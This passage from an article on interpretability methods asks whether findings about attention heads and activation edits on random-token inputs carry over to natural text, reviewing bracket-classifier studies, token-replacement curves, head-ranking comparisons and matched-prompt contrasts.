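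A model can also use the same weights differently on different inputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) analyses this for experiments that edit activations. If an edit adds a vector v to an activation h, and the next weight matrix W satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so the edit does not change that step's output. Other edits may activate pathways that are inactive on natural inputs, and these pathways can produce the behaviour the researcher expected. This undermines a claim about how the network normally works, but not one about what it can do.

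This problem also affects experiments on real text. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius r, and a researcher combines the first coordinate of the point (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r). The result, (r, r), is √2 · r from the disc's centre and so lies outside it. Grant and colleagues found that three common methods move activations away from their natural distribution. Disabling a head while a model processes Wikipedia text may therefore put the model in an unnatural state. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that real networks have no ground truth for which interventions succeed for the right reason.

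### Learned rules can generalise

Another reply is that a model which copies random tokens must have learned to copy from text, because it trained on little else. This is a good argument that copying helped the model predict some text during training, but it does not show that a particular head normally copies on text, or that every response to random tokens comes from a rule the model uses elsewhere.

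In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of generalisation in 270 small transformers trained to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. In training, every valid string was properly nested and every invalid one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could answer perfectly by checking the nesting or by counting brackets. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind.

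The researchers then used strings with equal numbers of brackets in the wrong order, such as "))((", on which the two rules disagree. Some models followed the nesting rule, others followed the counting rule, and a third group used only the first bracket. This third group cannot have relied on the first bracket alone for familiar strings, because that rule gets half of the invalid ones wrong. Like head B, these models therefore behaved differently on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. All of them were one-layer models trained without weight decay, a standard method of keeping weights small, so such cases may be less common in larger models.

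The behavior of individual heads also carried over only partly. Of the heads that tracked nesting on familiar strings, 77% also did so on the unfamiliar ones. A quarter of the heads of one type switched from attending to brackets that fit the nesting rule to attending to those that broke it.

When Li and colleagues forced all heads to spread their attention evenly, accuracy fell by an average of only 0.6% on familiar strings but changed substantially on unfamiliar ones. Across models, the two effects correlated at just 0.24. This correlation is hard to interpret because the effect on familiar strings varied so little, but it doesn't support the idea that a component's importance on one kind of input predicts its importance on another.

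Models with heads that tracked nesting on familiar strings were more likely to follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones, even though disabling some of these heads improved performance under that rule. The heads' attention patterns were therefore better evidence of which rule a model had learned than of how it applied the rule.

### Every corpus is partial too

Defenders can also point out that no corpus represents all text. For example, descriptions of BERT's neurons changed from one corpus to another. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models develop during training, warns that checking an explanation only on the distribution it came from can create an illusion of understanding. Unfamiliar inputs are a useful test of such explanations.

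This is a good reason to use random tokens as an additional test, but a corpus and a random sample are not equally informative about text. Suppose a corpus represents a share s of all the text we care about, and f has an average of μ on it. Since f lies between 0 and 1, its average over all the text must satisfy

sμ ≤ E_T[f] ≤ sμ + (1 − s).

With s = 0.3 and μ = 0.9, the average is between 0.27 and 0.97. This is a wide range, but a second corpus would narrow it. Uniform random sequences make up practically none of the text we care about, so s is almost 0 and the range is about 0 to 1, however many sequences we draw.

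### Experiments that connect random tokens to text

Instead of assuming that a result transfers, researchers can measure how it changes between the two kinds of input.

#### Replacing more and more tokens

One design replaces a fraction q of the tokens in a real passage with random ones and increases q from 0 to 1. How the effect changes with q suggests what it depends on. If it depends on single tokens, it should change in proportion to q. If it needs k neighbouring tokens to stay intact, it should shrink in proportion to (1 − q)^k. With k = 5, about 33% of such groups stay intact when q is 0.2, 3% when q is 0.5 and 0.03% when q is 0.8.

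Hase and colleagues used a similar design but removed words instead of replacing them at random. They trained classifiers from ten random seeds, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens, and compared five ways of filling or closing the gaps. The two best methods were hiding the tokens from the attention heads and replacing them with a mask token. Averaging over plausible words suggested by a language model produced more natural inputs but was often more than 10 percentage points worse, and the plausible words may have introduced false evidence. Such a curve therefore reflects both the information lost and the information added, so researchers should compare at least two kinds of replacement.

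#### Comparing the ranking of heads

To check whether an induction score carries over to real text, researchers can rank all heads on random tokens followed by a copy, then on real passages followed by a copy. In a model with 1,024 heads, the top 20 from two unrelated rankings would have only 0.4 heads in common on average, so even a modest overlap would be informative. Heads that rank high only on random tokens may fit the fallback hypothesis. The usual random-token test would miss heads that rank high only on real text.

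A model can partly predict repeated real text from associations it learned in training, and many words have been followed by several different words earlier in the text. It would help to report results separately for tokens that have been followed by only one other token so far. The unpublished experiment on distant context, described in the comments on *some common confusion about induction heads*, made a related comparison.

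Researchers can then inspect the heads directly with HeadVis, a tool described in 2026 on the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online publication for interpretability research. A user picks a head with an extreme score, looks at its attention on many real examples and traces which features cause that attention. One such head attends to approximate matches in poetry, then copies the token it finds, as an ordinary induction head would.

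#### Moving one step at a time

Another approach measures f on a series of inputs that gradually become more like text, such as uniform tokens, frequency-matched tokens, shuffled passages and intact passages. If μ_0, …, μ_k are the averages at each stage, then

μ_k − μ_0 = (μ_1 − μ_0) + … + (μ_k − μ_{k−1}),

so each step accounts for part of the total gap. Viswanathan and colleagues covered part of this range by shuffling blocks of different sizes.

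The share of an effect assigned to each step can depend on the order of the steps. Suppose an effect appears only when both tokenisation and word order are natural. Restoring tokenisation first would change nothing, so the whole effect would seem to come from word order. Restoring word order first would give the opposite answer. Testing all four combinations would show that the effect needs both.

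#### Comparing matched prompts

Pairs of natural prompts can isolate a much smaller difference than that between random tokens and text. In *Contrastive Projection*, Tuomi (2026) ran Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, on "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and converted the difference into scores for vocabulary entries. From layer 8 onwards, the highest-scoring entries included food words such as "fried" and "crispy". Such words did not stand out clearly in the scores from either prompt alone, because common words dominated both sets.

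The prompts need close matching. Tuomi compared a prompt about reading a novel with one about watching a lecture, ending both with "dull" or one with "dull" and the other with "boring". With mismatched final words, the difference between the activations was about six to ten times larger in layer 1, and word endings such as "ly" and "ers" hid the intended contrast until the last few layers. The readings also varied between five networks that differed only in their initial weights. All five made the same distinction, but their ten highest-scoring tokens had an average overlap of only 0.08.

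Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, used both matched sentences and meaningless input. The sentences in each pair differed in one or a few "pivotal" tokens, such as "herself" and "himself" after "Katherine can't help". They measured how much of the difference in perplexity between prompts containing these sentences came from the pivotal tokens. To check the method, they compared lists of nonsense words, one of which contained a real word. As expected, the real word accounted for most of the difference.

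On two grammar tasks, the pivotal tokens accounted for at most half. Prins and colleagues take this as a sign that models rely on cues other than the expected ones. Another explanation is that changing a word in a real sentence should also change what a reader expects next, including whether the sentence is about to end. A nonsense list creates few such expectations, so a result on one shows that the method can detect a pivotal token, but not how much that token should account for in a natural sentence.
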